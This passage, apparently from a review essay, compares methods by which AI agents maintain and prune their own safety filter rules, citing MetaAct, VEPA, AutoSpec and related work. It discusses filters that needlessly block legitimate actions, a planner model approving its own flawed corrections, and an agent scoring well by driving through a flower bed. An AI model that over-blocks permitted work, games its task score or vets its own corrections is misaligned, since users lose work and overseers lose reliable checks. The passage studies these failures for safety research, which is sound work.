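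MetaAct has a monitor that is meant to retire a rule if it performs badly over four uses. But only 2 of the 23 ScienceWorld rules were used four times, so the monitor was inactive in all the reported results. The effects of rules also accumulate. When Zhao and colleagues combined about 33 rules that had each passed the replay test, the share of blocked actions rose from 35 to as much as 51 per cent.

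A low success rate is also a poor reason to remove a rule. On WebShop, the agent that used written lessons deleted any lesson with a success rate below one half after three uses, although the agent succeeded in only 22 per cent of episodes overall. Even a lesson that doubled this rate to 44 per cent would be deleted at its first review 59 per cent of the time. Keeping the original lessons raised the score by 3.3 points, compared with 0.1 when the agent kept replacing them, though both gains could be due to chance.

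Language models don't reliably choose which rules to drop. *When Rules Learn* (2026) studies agents that maintain their own rules for searching legal cases. One model kept about 38 rules when its instructions called for roughly six, and another deleted several of its best rules.

Giving the system evidence about the actions it blocks works better. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for software agents. The filter can add, delete, rewrite, split and merge rules. A rule takes effect once 13 labelled cases support it and none contradicts it. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32, so the first contradiction suspends a rule that has only just taken effect. In tests on recorded actions, updates turned 3.8 per cent of previously correct decisions into wrong ones, compared with 8.5 per cent for the next most accurate method.

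Those tests provided labels for half of all actions, including ones that the filter would have refused. In a real deployment, somebody would have to review refused actions to get such labels. This needn't take long. If 30 per cent of a rule's blocks are needless, checking nine blocks at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one needless block. Someone can review a blocked action without letting it happen, so this check is as safe as a permission query.

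Often the right correction is an exception. In *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people label an agent's past runs as safe or unsafe, and a program edits the existing rules to fit. For example, it might allow an agent to delete files if they are temporary. On new coding tasks, the edits cut false alarms from 31 to 2, and the number of unsafe runs missed fell from one to none out of 38. A version that chose edits in a simpler way removed every false alarm but missed 26 of the 38 unsafe runs, because it had fitted its training examples too closely. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) guards against this by trying to falsify each new rule before adopting it. For example, its system narrowed a rule about any calendar request that mentioned "reschedule" after the rule failed these tests.

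An agent may also have to relax a rule because the rule's author made a wrong assumption about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that checks such assumptions while the agent runs and weakens the rules only when it has to. This helps when a rule makes the task impossible, but not when the rule is merely unnecessary.

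### When a system approves its own rules

In the robot planner of Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 has to approve the inspector's corrections before the system learns from them. The same model also wrote the plan. If it lacks the information that a certain liquid is flammable, it may plan to put the liquid near a heater and then approve a correction that leaves it there, and the system would learn from that correction. A useful test would count the approved corrections that a person would have rejected.

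MetaAct's replay test is more independent because it is ordinary code, which a persuasive explanation from the model can't influence. However, the recordings come from the agent's own behaviour, and the task score decides which episodes count as successful. Suppose a delivery robot gets full marks for arriving on time and has often done so by driving across a flower bed. If 20 per cent of its effective actions in successful episodes took place there, a rule against crossing the bed would block them, and the replay test would reject the rule. The test can therefore reject a rule that would correct bad behaviour, unless people also label some successful episodes as unacceptable.

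VEPA can count the same evidence twice, because a language model writes a rule to fit past cases and those cases then count as support for the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rule look more reliable than it is. They suggest counting only held-out cases or feedback that arrives after the system has written the rule. New rules would then take longer to take effect, and the agent could repeat the original mistake in the meantime. The threshold is also lenient, since a rule that only just passes has nearly an even chance of being wrong more than 5 per cent of the time, even if the evidence is unbiased.
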